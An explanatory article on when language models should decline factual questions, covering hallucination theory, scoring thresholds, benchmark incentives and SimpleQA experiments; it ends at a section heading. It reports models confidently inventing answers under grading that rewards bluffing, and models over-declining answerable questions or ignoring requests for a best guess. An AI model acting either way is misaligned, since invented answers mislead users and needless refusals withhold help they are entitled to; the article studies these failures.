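# When a language model should say it does not know: declining questions beyond its knowledge, and how failures spread misinformation

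## What it means for a model to decline for lack of knowledge

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, word by word, what is likely to come next. Its developers first train it on a very large body of text, then train it further to behave as an assistant. People ask such models factual questions through chatbots like ChatGPT. For some of these questions the model has no good answer, and it can either say so or write something that only looks like an answer.

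In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) describe asking three chatbots "What does PGGB stand for?" on 11 November 2025. ChatGPT, running GPT-5, said the letters can mean different things and gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" and added that the fund trades on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek began with "Of course!" and answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers are wrong. A reliable human assistant would have admitted not knowing or asked where the user had seen the letters, but none of the chatbots did either.

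One prompt on one day can't establish an error rate. The example is also dated, since OpenAI withdrew GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. But it illustrates nearly everything that the subject's basic vocabulary has to cover.

Parametric knowledge is what a model can recall from its trained weights (the numbers that training adjusts), without a search engine or a supplied document. A knowledge gap is a question that the model cannot reliably answer correctly from this knowledge, even if a random guess would occasionally be right. Such gaps are unavoidable, because no training text contains everything and some facts follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues use birthdays as an example. Einstein's birthday appears in many documents, and models seldom get it wrong. A birthday mentioned in only one obituary is much harder to learn, and one that appears nowhere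 in the training text cannot be inferred from other people's birthdays.

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model states confidently. The three expansions of PGGB are all hallucinations, but Claude's is less plausible because its initials begin PHGG, while the other two fit the letters. Misinformation is false information in circulation, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. An invented expansion is only a hallucination while one user has seen it. It becomes misinformation if that user copies it into a glossary and colleagues start using it.

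A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues borrow an analogy with a weather forecaster. On days when a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. A language model's confidence may be a figure or phrase in its reply, or it may be internal, such as the probability the model assigns to its own output. Good calibration makes it possible for a model to decline when it should, but doesn't ensure that it will. A perfectly calibrated model could still use the same tone for an answer with a 30% chance of being right as for Einstein's birthday.

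### Four outcomes

Abstention, or declining, means responding that knowledge or certainty is lacking instead of giving a definite answer. When a question has one right answer, there are four possible outcomes, depending on whether the model answers and whether its answer would be correct.

| | The model answers | The model declines |
|---|---|---|
| **Its answer would be right** | Correct answer | Over-abstention |
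| **Its answer would be wrong** | Wrong answer (a hallucination, if plausible and confident) | Warranted abstention |

Over-abstention, the less familiar failure, is declining a question the model could have answered correctly. For example, a model might reply "I don't know" when asked for the capital of France, even though it would have named Paris if pressed. This withholds a useful answer for no gain. A model that declined every question would never misinform anyone, but nobody would use it. Every attempt to make a model more cautious risks over-abstention, because caution removes right answers along with wrong ones.

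So the number of questions a model declines matters less than which ones. Imagine a model that would answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly and 40 wrongly. One cautious version of it declines 40 questions, of which 30 would have gone wrong and 10 would have gone right. That leaves 50 correct answers and 10 wrong ones. Another version also declines 40 questions but picks them at random, and on average it ends with 36 correct answers and 24 wrong ones. The two versions decline equally often, yet the random one gives more than twice as many wrong answers and fewer right ones. (These figures are invented, but the arithmetic holds for any test of this kind.)

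The right-hand column of the table is hard to fill in practice, because a tester who sees "I don't know" has to find out some other way what the model would have answered, for instance by asking again and telling it to guess. Many models also vary their replies from one attempt to the next, so there is only a probability that an answer "would be right".

### Declining and its neighbours

Researchers often use "abstention" more broadly than this. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on the subject, defines it as any refusal to answer a query and groups the reasons for refusing under three perspectives.

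The query perspective covers questions that are ambiguous or incomplete, questions that no human or model could answer, and questions that come with documents that are insufficient or contradict one another. Under the model-knowledge perspective, a model should abstain if its confidence is too low or its chance of error too high. The human-values perspective covers requests that could compromise safety, privacy or fairness, and requests for the model's personal opinions.

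Wen and colleagues turn this into a formula with three scores, each from 0 to 1. The function *a* scores how answerable the query is, *c* scores the model's confidence in its response, and *h* scores how well the query and response accord with human values. The system abstains fully if any score is 0 and answers fully if all three are 1. In between, a function *M* combines the scores to determine how far the system abstains. The system's designer chooses *M*, and the survey lists options that include weighted averages, logical operations and thresholds.

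The choice of *M* matters because a question's harmlessness should not make up for the model's ignorance of the answer. The PGGB question is harmless, so *h* is 1. Suppose it is also fully answerable, so *a* is 1, and that the model's confidence is only 0.1. A plain average of the three scores is 0.7, which seems high enough to answer, although the answer would be wrong nine times out of ten. A separate threshold on confidence avoids this problem and keeps the reasons for declining distinct.

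Declining for lack of knowledge differs from refusing on grounds of harm. A model that refuses to explain how to make a poison may well have the information in its weights. One rough way to distinguish the two is to imagine giving the model a reliable document that contains the answer. This would remove the reason for declining if the model lacked knowledge, but not if it refused because of harm.

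The wording of a reply does not always reveal why a model declined. Wen and colleagues distinguish five kinds of abstention wording: the model states that it cannot assist, refutes the query, sets out several perspectives without preferring any, answers cautiously with a disclaimer about risk, or cites a lack of knowledge or certainty. Only the last fits the narrow sense of declining. A bare "I can't help with that" could reflect a lack of knowledge or some other reason for refusing. Some researchers detect abstentions by matching key words, so a careless count can easily mix the two.

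Asking for clarification is also related to declining, and it is appropriate when the user has the missing information. Someone who found "PGGB" in a genetics paper may need a different answer from someone who found it on a shopping site. But even after learning where the letters came from, a model may not know what they mean and still have to decline. In the November test, ChatGPT reasonably noted that the meaning depends on context, but then gave a false meaning without a caveat about its own knowledge.

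A hedged reply gives an answer with a caveat attached, as in "I would guess that it stands for...". Wen and colleagues class a reply as partial abstention when it says it cannot answer and then suggests an answer anyway. Such a reply does not fit any single column of the table above. Kalai and colleagues, who also sort replies into correct, incorrect and abstaining, acknowledge that their scheme is deliberately simple and omits hedged wording. How much of a hedge readers remember is a separate, empirical question.

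A model with web access can look up facts that its weights do not hold, so it can answer some questions it would otherwise have to decline. It will still need to decline others, because some facts, such as an unlisted birthday, cannot be found online, and a search may return irrelevant or wrong pages. In those cases, even with the search results, the model must still decide whether to answer or decline.

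### When declining serves the user, and when a guess is better

The most obvious reason for declining is that users cannot see which answers are guesses. A model can write as fluently about an obscure topic such as PGGB as it does about Einstein. People usually ask a chatbot a factual question because they do not know the answer, so they have trouble noticing errors. If the model declines when it would be guessing, its remaining answers become more trustworthy, and the user learns that the question needs checking elsewhere.

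Errors also do more harm in some settings than in others. Kalai and colleagues compare inventing a meaning for the acronym PGGB, which wastes some time, with overestimating the capacity limit on an elevator sign, which could injure people. A model with a 70% chance of being right might reasonably answer the question about the acronym and decline the one about the elevator. The more harm a mistake would do, the more likely an answer must be to be right before giving it is better than declining. Users rarely state how sure they need the model to be, so it has to infer the stakes from context, and the same words may come from a student revising for a quiz or from an engineer ordering the sign.

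Whether a model declines also affects what the user does next. A user who reads "I don't know what PGGB stands for" still has an open question, and may ask a colleague or go back to the document where the letters appeared. If the model answers "Perfect Guard Group Buy" instead, the user may well stop looking, so the false answer also prevents the search that would have found the true one. This argument assumes that a better source exists and that the user can reach it, which is more plausible for an acronym in an office memo than for a question the user has already taken everywhere else.

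A tentative answer can still be more useful than none, and any policy on declining has to allow for this. A programmer who half-remembers a command would rather have three candidates than an apology, because trying them takes seconds and a wrong one produces an error message. A reader tracing a quotation may be glad of a likely author as a starting point, even at even odds. In both cases, checking is easy and the user knows it is needed. Where either condition fails, a wrong answer may go undetected. If the user explicitly asks for a best guess, a model that declines is ignoring its instructions, even if declining seems modest.

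People who favor declining and people who favor guessing seem to disagree mostly about how easily the user can check the answer, how bad a mistake would be, and whether the reply makes its uncertainty clear. Neither "always answer" nor "decline when in doubt" is a sensible rule for a product that serves both the student and the engineer.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The revision of 29 October 2026, announced in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, organises the guidance around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A well-hedged guess could meet that standard as well as a refusal. According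 to OpenAI, an earlier update, of 18 August 2026, added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. A false premise calls for a correction, and the model needs some knowledge to make one. If someone asks why a scientist won a prize that she never won, answering "I don't know" would leave the mistake uncorrected.

Kalai and colleagues, some of whom work at OpenAI, wrote in April 2026 that the company gives only a vague ranking for deciding whether to answer or decline: a correct answer is better than no answer, and no answer is better than a wrong one. Few people would dispute this order, but it doesn't specify how much better each outcome is than the next. Whether a model with a 60% chance of being right should answer depends on the size of the probable gain and the possible loss.

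OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks its principles by authority, with root-level rules above user-level and guideline-level defaults, which users or developers can override. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the principles from another 2025 version. "Do not lie" is at the user level, while "Express uncertainty" and asking clarifying questions are separate principles at the weaker guideline level. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, guidelines are still weak defaults after the October 2026 revision, and context can override them without an explicit instruction. The PGGB answers would be lies only if the chatbots had the truth and hid it, so the weaker principle in the 2025 list applied most directly to hallucination.

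Anthropic, the developer of Claude, also works from a written statement of principles, which it calls a constitution. According to thezvi, OpenAI's document consists of principles and rules of action, while Anthropic's emphasizes character and virtue. In principle, this difference affects how a model decides when to decline. A developer can state how a rule about uncertainty ranks among other rules, but a model trained towards an honest character has to judge case by case what honesty requires.

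Stated policy is weak evidence of how a model behaves. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI admits its current models do not yet fully reflect the October text. OpenAI's alignment blog gives Model Spec compliance rates from the company's own evaluation of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The company reports improvement in honesty and transparency, among other areas. But the overall rates combine honesty with other matters, such as handling sensitive situations and conflicting instructions, so a model could score well and still invent a meaning for PGGB.

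## Why guessing pays in training and when declining is the better choice

OpenAI ranks correct answers, no answers and wrong answers from best to worst, but doesn't specify how much better each is than the next. If we assign a numerical value to each outcome, we can calculate when a model should decline to answer. The same calculation shows why the usual ways of training and grading models favor guessing.

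### The threshold rule

If a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points (the error penalty), then a model with probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p)L points on average by answering. This exceeds the 0 points for declining only if p(1 + L) > L, so the model should answer if p is above the threshold t = L/(1 + L) and decline if p is below it.

With L = 0 the threshold is 0, so any answer with some chance of being right beats declining. With L = 1 an error cancels one correct answer, and the threshold is 50%. The threshold rises to 75% with L = 3 and 90% with L = 9. For the model with a 70% chance of being right, answering about the acronym with L = 1 scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average. Answering about the elevator sign with L = 9 scores 0.7 − 2.7 = −2 points on average, so the model should decline.

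An examiner can get the same behavior without negative marks by giving 1 point for a correct answer, t points for declining and nothing for an error. If declining scores three quarters of a point, answering gives a higher expected score only when the chance of being correct is above 75%. Kalai and colleagues show that the two schemes are equivalent except for the scale of the scores, and they use the second in their experiment because its incentives are simpler to understand.

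None of this began with language models. Engineers who build classifiers speak of a reject option, which lets a machine that reads handwritten forms, for example, pass a smudged letter to a clerk. Kalai and colleagues call error penalties a classic approach and credit C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). The tradeoff in Chow's title is between the share of cases a system handles and the share it gets wrong. Suppose that a model faces 100 questions, and that it would be right 95% of the time on 40 of them, 80% on 20, 60% on another 20 and 20% on the last 20. If it knows these chances and follows the rule, it does as follows (the figures are invented):

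| Penalty L | Threshold t | Answered | Correct | Wrong | Score | Score if it answered everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100 | 70 | 30 | 70 | 70 |
| 1 | 50% | 80 | 66 | 14 | 52 | 40 |
| 3 | 75% | 60 | 54 | 6 | 36 | −20 |
| 9 | 90% | 40 | 38 | 2 | 20 | −200 |

As the model becomes more cautious, it gives up more right answers for each wrong one it avoids. Moving from the first row to the second avoids 16 wrong answers and gives up 4 right ones, while moving from the third to the fourth avoids only 4 wrong answers and gives up 16 right ones. No row is best for everybody, because each is based on a different penalty for a wrong answer.

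The rule also assumes that p is accurate. If a model is 95% sure of answers that turn out to be right 60% of the time, it will answer even when L = 9 and lose an average of 3 points per question. So a model can fail because its confidence is wrong or because training has taught it to answer however unsure it is. Kalai and colleagues focus mostly on the second problem, but they begin by asking where false answers come from.

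### Why true text still produces false text

Some of the text used in pretraining, the first stage of training, is false, and models repeat some of it. But Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining would produce errors even if all the text were true.

Kalai and colleagues prove that a language model errs if it matches the statistics of its training text in one particular respect and the text contains things the model could not learn. The result cannot extend to every possible language model, because some never err. Examples are a model that replies "I don't know" to everything, one that only recites its training documents, and one that matches the true distribution of text perfectly, though this last would need unlimited data.

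Take all the plausible texts a model might write, and split them into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors. The error rate, err, is the probability that a text the model generates belongs to E. Next, imagine a quiz in which each item is a text and the task is to mark it valid or not. Half of the items are valid texts, which turn up as often as they do in the training distribution. The other half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this quiz, because it assigns a probability to every text. It marks a text valid if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and invalid otherwise. Write err_iiv for the share of the quiz it gets wrong (the subscript stands for "is it valid"). The theorem is:

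err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid texts, and δ measures how far the model departs from the statistics of real text. It is the gap between the share of real text that the model gives a probability above 1/|E| and the same share for the model's own output.

The bound comes from the two ways of failing the quiz. One is to accept an error. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the quiz, but the model accepts an error only if it generates that text with a probability above 1/|E|. The errors it accepts therefore make up at least twice as large a share of its output as of the quiz.

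In the other case, the model rejects a valid text. Suppose the texts it rejects make up a share b of real language, and therefore b/2 of the quiz. If δ is small, texts to which the model assigns low probability also make up about a share b of its own output. Very little of that share can be valid, since there are only |V| valid texts and each low-probability text has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be errors. Adding the two cases gives the factor of 2 and the two subtracted terms.

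A model that cannot tell valid texts from errors will generate errors at about twice the rate at which it misclassifies texts. If it does no better than chance on some kind of fact, err_iiv for that kind is one half and the bound approaches 100%. The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones, as with a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates and one right one.

This also explains which errors to expect. Pretrained models rarely misspell words, because spelling follows patterns and a model can learn to recognize a misspelling. Errors are more likely with birthdays, which follow no pattern. In other cases a pattern exists but the model represents it badly. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the same work, gives the example of counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials,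 although the answer is 1. Models process text in chunks of several letters, which hides the spelling. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and got it right.

Invented references may be the same kind of error as the letter-counting mistakes. Most real references should appear many times in the training text, because authors, publishers and libraries all list them, yet models are notorious for inventing others. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. This explanation is plausible, but they don't test it.

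### The singleton rate

For facts without a pattern, the theorem leads to an estimate that depends on how often each fact appears. A question is a singleton if it appears with an answer exactly once among the N training examples. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N.

The singleton rate is based on an idea of Alan Turing's. If a birdwatcher has logged 100 sightings and 20 of them are of species seen only once, the chance that the next sighting is of a new species is about 20%. In the same way, the singleton rate estimates how often a model will meet a question whose answer was never in its training text.

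The proof uses a neat trick, which Kalai and colleagues set out in the supplement to their paper. If an answer follows no pattern and never appeared in training, the training could not have depended on it. One may as well imagine that chance picks the true answer after the training has finished. The model's verdicts on that question in the quiz are then no better than coin tosses. Putting this into the theorem gives, with a probability of at least 99%:

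err ≥ sr − 2/(number of wrong answers) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Suppose that 20% of the training examples are singletons, each question is about a birthday with 364 wrong dates, N is 100 million and δ is 0. The second term is 2/364, or about 0.5 percentage points, and the third is about 145.5/10,000, or 1.5 points. This leaves a floor of just under 18% on the hallucination rate. With only a million examples, the third term grows to nearly 12 points and the floor falls to about 8%. With ten thousand, the third term exceeds 90 points and the floor is below zero, so the bound is uninformative. The rule of thumb that a 20% singleton rate means at least 20% hallucinations therefore holds for very large training sets, where the corrections are small.

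A calibrated model can also come close to this floor. Kalai and colleagues describe a learner that memorizes every answer it has seen. On a question it has never seen answered, it declines at exactly the rate found in the training distribution and otherwise picks a date at random. In the same example, its error rate would be at most about 20.1%.

This learner shows why adding "I don't know" to the training text would not solve the problem. The people who wrote the text declined when *they* did not know the answer. A model that imitates them learns how often people decline a certain kind of question, and that rate does not depend on which birthdays appeared in its training text.

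The bound is lower for some kinds of facts than for others. Country capitals appear so often in training data that their singleton rate is near zero, so the bound is zero, and models rarely get them wrong. According to Kalai and colleagues, later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely corroborate the relationship between hallucinations, the singleton rate and calibration.

An earlier version of the theorem, by Kalai and Vempala (2024), left out prompts and abstentions. *Innovation* (2026) points out that it also defined a fact as anything the training distribution can produce, whether or not it is true. A model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating if it wrote a true sentence that Wikipedia lacks. The newer theorem instead divides texts into valid ones and errors, and this division can be based on truth. But it assumes that the training text contains no errors, and the singleton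 result also assumes that each question has one right answer that can be written in only one way. Real text breaks both assumptions, so Kalai and colleagues expect the true error rates of pretrained models to be higher.

### Why the floor does not bind a model trained to decline

A large δ would weaken the bound, but δ is small after pretraining. If a model gave too much or too little probability to its high-probability texts as a group, scaling all their probabilities down or up by one factor would improve its predictions. Pretraining rewards such improvements, so it tends to remove the mismatch.

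Later training has other aims. A model that answers the birthday questions it has seen and declines all the others makes no errors. In the example above, about a fifth of real text consists of birthdays that this model would never write, so its δ is about 0.20. This cancels the singleton rate and removes the floor.

Kalai and colleagues accordingly write that models which don't hallucinate should be poorly calibrated. Their measure of calibration, δ, compares the model's output with the statistics of text, not its confidence with how often it is right. The model in the example has a large δ because it says "I don't know" more often than people do. Its confidence in its answers can still be perfectly accurate, which is the kind of calibration that is supposed to help a model decline.

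A large δ is necessary but not sufficient for avoiding these errors. The preprint reproduces OpenAI's own plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning (training that rewards the model for preferred responses). GPT-4 still hallucinated despite this change. Later training can move a model away from imitation in any direction, depending on what developers reward.

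### What right-or-wrong grading rewards

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. This is the case L = 0, so the threshold is 0 and declining can never be the best choice. A random guess at a birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. However uncertain the model is, guessing has the higher average score as long as some answer has a chance of being right. For the same reason, a student should answer every question in an exam without negative marking.

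Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards, as they stood in June 2025, and found that nine gave no credit for declining. The exception was WildBench, where a model grades replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Even this scale seems to favor guessing over declining, because a reply that does not help the user gets 3 or 4 points, while a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. Many of the tests also use models as graders, and these sometimes accept long wrong answers, which further rewards bluffing.

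The survey covers only ten benchmarks, from four hand-picked leaderboards. One of the four, the Open LLM Leaderboard, stopped updating in 2025. HELM, a collection of several hundred evaluations, includes some that treat "I don't know" as the right answer, but none of those are on the leaderboard it features first. Still, developers quote the surveyed benchmarks when they launch a model, which supports the claim that headline scores mostly don't distinguish a wrong answer from no answer.

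Web search doesn't change these incentives, because the same grading still rewards a guess whenever a search fails.

Kalai and colleagues say that developers use test scores to choose their data, architectures and training methods, so tests that reward guessing lead to models that guess. This fits what is publicly known about how companies develop models, but the paper has no experiment showing that models guess less after developers change a test.

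Accuracy scores can be misleading. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and declined 2.6%. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined 63.2%. o4-mini has the higher accuracy, although it made nearly four times as many errors. OpenAI still released GPT-5-mini, so companies must consider more than accuracy on such a test when they decide what to release.

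Kalai and colleagues also ran both models with an instruction to make their best guess, because only fully correct answers would receive credit. GPT-5-mini now declined 1.5% of the questions and got 21.8% right, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%. It gave about 62 more answers per 100 questions than before, but its correct answers rose by only about 6, a net figure because replies vary between runs. Roughly nine in ten of the extra answers were therefore wrong, so GPT-5-mini had been right to decline most of those questions.

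### Open rubrics and the SimpleQA experiment

The instruction to guess is an example of what Kalai and colleagues call an open rubric, a question that comes with its scoring rules for errors and abstentions. Some exams work this way. According to the preprint, India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams and earlier versions of the American SAT have penalized wrong answers, and students know the rules before they start.

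The paper proposes stating the penalty for wrong answers in the tests that people already pay attention to, rather than creating another test of hallucination. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* makes the same case for a general audience, arguing that a few extra tests will achieve little while the main scoreboards reward lucky guesses. When the penalty is stated, one model can also do best under every penalty by adjusting when it declines, whereas a secret penalty will favor a cautious model at some values and a bold one at others.

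To test the idea, Kalai and colleagues asked which kind of grading would encourage a developer to adopt a simple consistency check that reduces hallucinations. The model answers a question twice, independently, and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, the system returns the first answer. Otherwise, it replies "I don't know". This should work because a model that is guessing will often guess differently the second time.

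They ran the check in February 2026 on all of SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-4.1 graded the answers. The paper gives scores for L = 0, which is the share correct, and L = 1, which is the share correct minus the share wrong. Subtracting the second score from the first gives the share wrong. The table shows the results per 100 questions, first without the check and then with it. Rounding in the published scores could shift a figure by a point or two.

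| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 1 → 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 7 → 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 4 → 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 33 → 46 |

For GPT-5, the check removed 30 wrong answers and 7 right ones. Most users would accept that trade, but a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would show only the fall from 49 to 42. All four models lost accuracy, but a penalty of little more than half a point per error would have made the check worthwhile for every one of them.

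A repeat of the experiment used open rubrics. Each question came with a statement of how much credit declining would earn, at levels that correspond to L = 0, 1, 3 and 9. Under these rubrics, the check improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero.

At zero, accuracy rose by only one or two points, and the gain came from a different method than the one that had lowered accuracy before. A check that returns "I don't know" makes no sense when the instructions are to always guess, so the researchers replaced it with a prompt that picks the better of the two answers. The result still shows that a system can use its extra effort to decline when errors are penalized and to choose a better guess when they are not, without losing on either measure.

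Stating the scoring rules also helped. At L = 1, GPT-5 scored 0.05 without the rules, 0.18 with them, and 0.30 with the check as well. Grok 4 went from 0.02 to 0.22 to 0.26. Claude Opus 4.5 adjusted in the opposite direction. When it was told to guess at L = 0, its accuracy rose from 37% to 46%, so it could perhaps have correctly answered a quarter of the questions it had been declining. Declining such questions would be right at a threshold of 50%, but under ordinary accuracy grading it lowered the model's accuracy by nine points.

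The models declined more as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough. At the higher penalties, L = 3 and L = 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so always replying "I don't know" would have scored higher. A negative score at L = 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model chose to give were right, even though the rubric instructed it to answer only when it was more than 75% confident. Hidden penalties are therefore only part of the problem, because these models either overestimated their chances of being right or did not act on those estimates.

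The experiment is a demonstration, which Kalai and colleagues describe as stylized. They used default settings and did not adjust for cost, so the results should not be used to rank the four models. There is also some doubt about one model's version, because the paper lists GPT-5 but a copy of the notes to the code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, lists GPT-5.2. SimpleQA consists of short questions with one answer each. With a longer task such as a biography, two attempts could agree on most points and differ on others, and the check would need a way to decide which parts to keep.

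### Is hallucination inevitable anyway?

Some theorists think better incentives cannot eliminate wrong answers. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu and colleagues (2024) use results from learning theory to argue that no language model can learn every computable function, and therefore that any model used as a general problem solver will sometimes give a wrong output.

In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have only been pretrained. As a counterexample, they describe a program that anyone could build and that never hallucinates. It answers questions using a calculator and a fixed database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

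The two sides are partly using "hallucination" in different senses. Xu and colleagues show that no model can always give the right output. Kalai and colleagues agree, but add that a model need not give a wrong one, because it can decline. If hallucination means a confident falsehood, their reply succeeds. But the program in their counterexample would be useless for most of what people ask a chatbot. It shows that a model without hallucinations is possible, but leaves open how much usefulness such a model would have to give up.

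The preprint cites Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) and Kalavasis and colleagues (2025), who find that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or fail to produce some valid text. Declining amounts to choosing the second. This trade-off resembles the one in the table of invented figures above, where fewer wrong answers always came with fewer right ones.

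### Do users want a model that declines?

Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield accepts much of the mathematics but objects to the remedy. In a 2025 essay published by Live Science as *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, he argues that confidence thresholds would reduce hallucinations but spoil the product. According to Briefly's *Fixing Hallucinations Would Destroy ChatGPT, Expert Finds*, he expects users would soon leave if ChatGPT replied "I don't know" to even 30% of their questions. Xing adds that working out how certain an answer is takes more computation than giving one, and that this gap will remain even as chips and energy get cheaper.

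The 30% figure comes from a thought experiment, not a finding about users. Companies already sell models that decline more than that on obscure questions. Claude Opus 4.5 declined about 33% of SimpleQA questions without any check, and GPT-5-mini declined 63%. These rates are weaker evidence than they seem, though, because how often a model declines in ordinary use depends on what its users ask, and SimpleQA is full of questions that few people would ever ask.

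Xing is right that the consistency check costs more to run, because it needs two answers and a judgment, while an ordinary chatbot needs only one answer. But much of GPT-5's improvement at L = 1 came from a sentence or two of instructions, without a second attempt.

His point about business incentives is harder to answer. Kalai and colleagues assume that developers follow the leaderboards, so fixing the leaderboards would fix the models. If developers instead follow paying customers, and customers prefer confident answers, new scoring rules would change the rankings but leave the products much the same. Open rubrics don't force anyone to be cautious, and a company could use the same controllable model to guess at every opportunity. Neither the paper nor the essay measures which of the two pressures is stronger.

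### What if nobody states a threshold?

Kalai and colleagues themselves acknowledge another difficulty: users rarely state a threshold, so a test that leaves out the scoring rule is closer to everyday use than one with an open rubric. A model could learn to decline sensibly only when it sees a rubric, and otherwise keep guessing. GPT-5 scored 0.05 without the rule and 0.18 with it, so the difference can be large.

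Kalai and colleagues suggest putting the threshold in the system message, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. The maker of a medical reference tool could set it at 90%, and the maker of a quiz game could set it at zero. This works for products with a single purpose, but a general chatbot would still have to judge the stakes from the question. Kalai and colleagues concede that a test without stated rules could measure this skill if someone first decided how bad each kind of mistake is. They propose open rubrics partly to avoid that decision.

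### Errors on facts the model knows

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that many errors have a source other than missing knowledge. In one example, a user wants to go to a car wash 50 meters away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking. They surely have the information that a car wash is for cars, but their answer follows the association between short distances and walking.

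For their main test, Hu and colleagues wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that fits both scientists, then a fact that rules one out, and the model must choose between them. They also asked the model separately about the decisive fact for each scientist. This let them distinguish errors caused by ignorance from errors in using what the model knows.

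When the prompt gave only the two scientists' names, error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 37.2% for the non-reasoning version of DeepSeek V3.2. Knowing the facts made a clear difference. GPT-5.2 in its high-effort setting erred on 6% of the questions where it had got both separate facts right, and on 37% of the others. But depending on the model and setting, models had both facts right in 36% to 80% of their errors, and both wrong in at most 5.5%. When the researchers put the scientists' profiles in the prompt, six of the eight configurations made no errors.

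Hu and colleagues explain this with a model in which associations that are frequent in the training text outweigh the detail that should decide the answer. The evidence for that explanation is weaker than the evidence for the errors. Their proof assumes that the prompt does not change the relative weight of the two candidates, which comes close to assuming the result. They also tested whether models simply prefer the more famous scientist and found the reverse, with fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. They conclude that the misleading associations must be more specific, such as a link between a person and an award.

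These results are consistent with the theorem of Kalai and colleagues, which allows for errors from a poor model as well as from missing facts. But they limit what the singleton rate can explain, because a model can fail to use a fact that appears many times in its training text. We can also learn little from them about declining, since the model had to pick one of the two scientists and any other reply counted as an error.

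The threshold rule still applies to such cases, because it depends on how likely the answer is to be right, whatever the reason for the doubt. In practice, though, a strong association may make a model so confident in the name of the wrong scientist that its confidence is well above the threshold, and it will answer. A consistency check may not help either, because the model may follow the same association again and repeat the wrong answer.

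## Measuring how often models decline factual questions they would get wrong

An examiner who reads a wrong answer cannot tell whether the model lacked the fact or failed to use it. But the examiner can ask only questions that have a known answer, so that "I don't know" points to a gap in the model and not to a flaw in the question. OpenAI's SimpleQA works this way, and so does AA-Omniscience, a test from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. (AbstentionBench and similar tests include questions that nobody could answer, and they need a different kind of scoring.)

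### How a question set is made

A usable question has one short answer that a grader can check. People wrote the questions in SimpleQA by hand, and some mistakes got through. In 2025 Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a cleaned-up version, *SimpleQA Verified*. They cut the set to 1,000 questions by removing near-duplicates, dealing with doubtful reference answers and balancing the topics.

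Wrong reference answers matter more as models improve. If 3% of reference answers were wrong, a model that knew everything would still appear to make three errors per 100 questions. That would hardly affect a comparison between models that make 20 and 75 errors per 100 questions, but it would obscure the difference between models that make one and two.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe a more automated method in *AA-Omniscience*. The original version of their test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, including law, health and software engineering. A program built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote questions from facts in authoritative publications, then revised or discarded any that were ambiguous or depended on the wording of one source. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has more than one answer, so the program narrowed it to a Privy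 Council case decided in 2020. It discarded a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last changed, because that would test knowledge of a web page more than of programming. People then reviewed the results.

Jackson and colleagues also tried the questions on models from several companies and used the results to keep the final set hard. AA-Omniscience favors questions that only an expert would know, so a model that gets 40% of the set wrong may do much better in everyday use. They warn that the questions could favor models in GPT-5's family because GPT-5 helped write them. All the questions are in English, and many of the sources come from English-speaking countries.

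### How a grader sorts the replies

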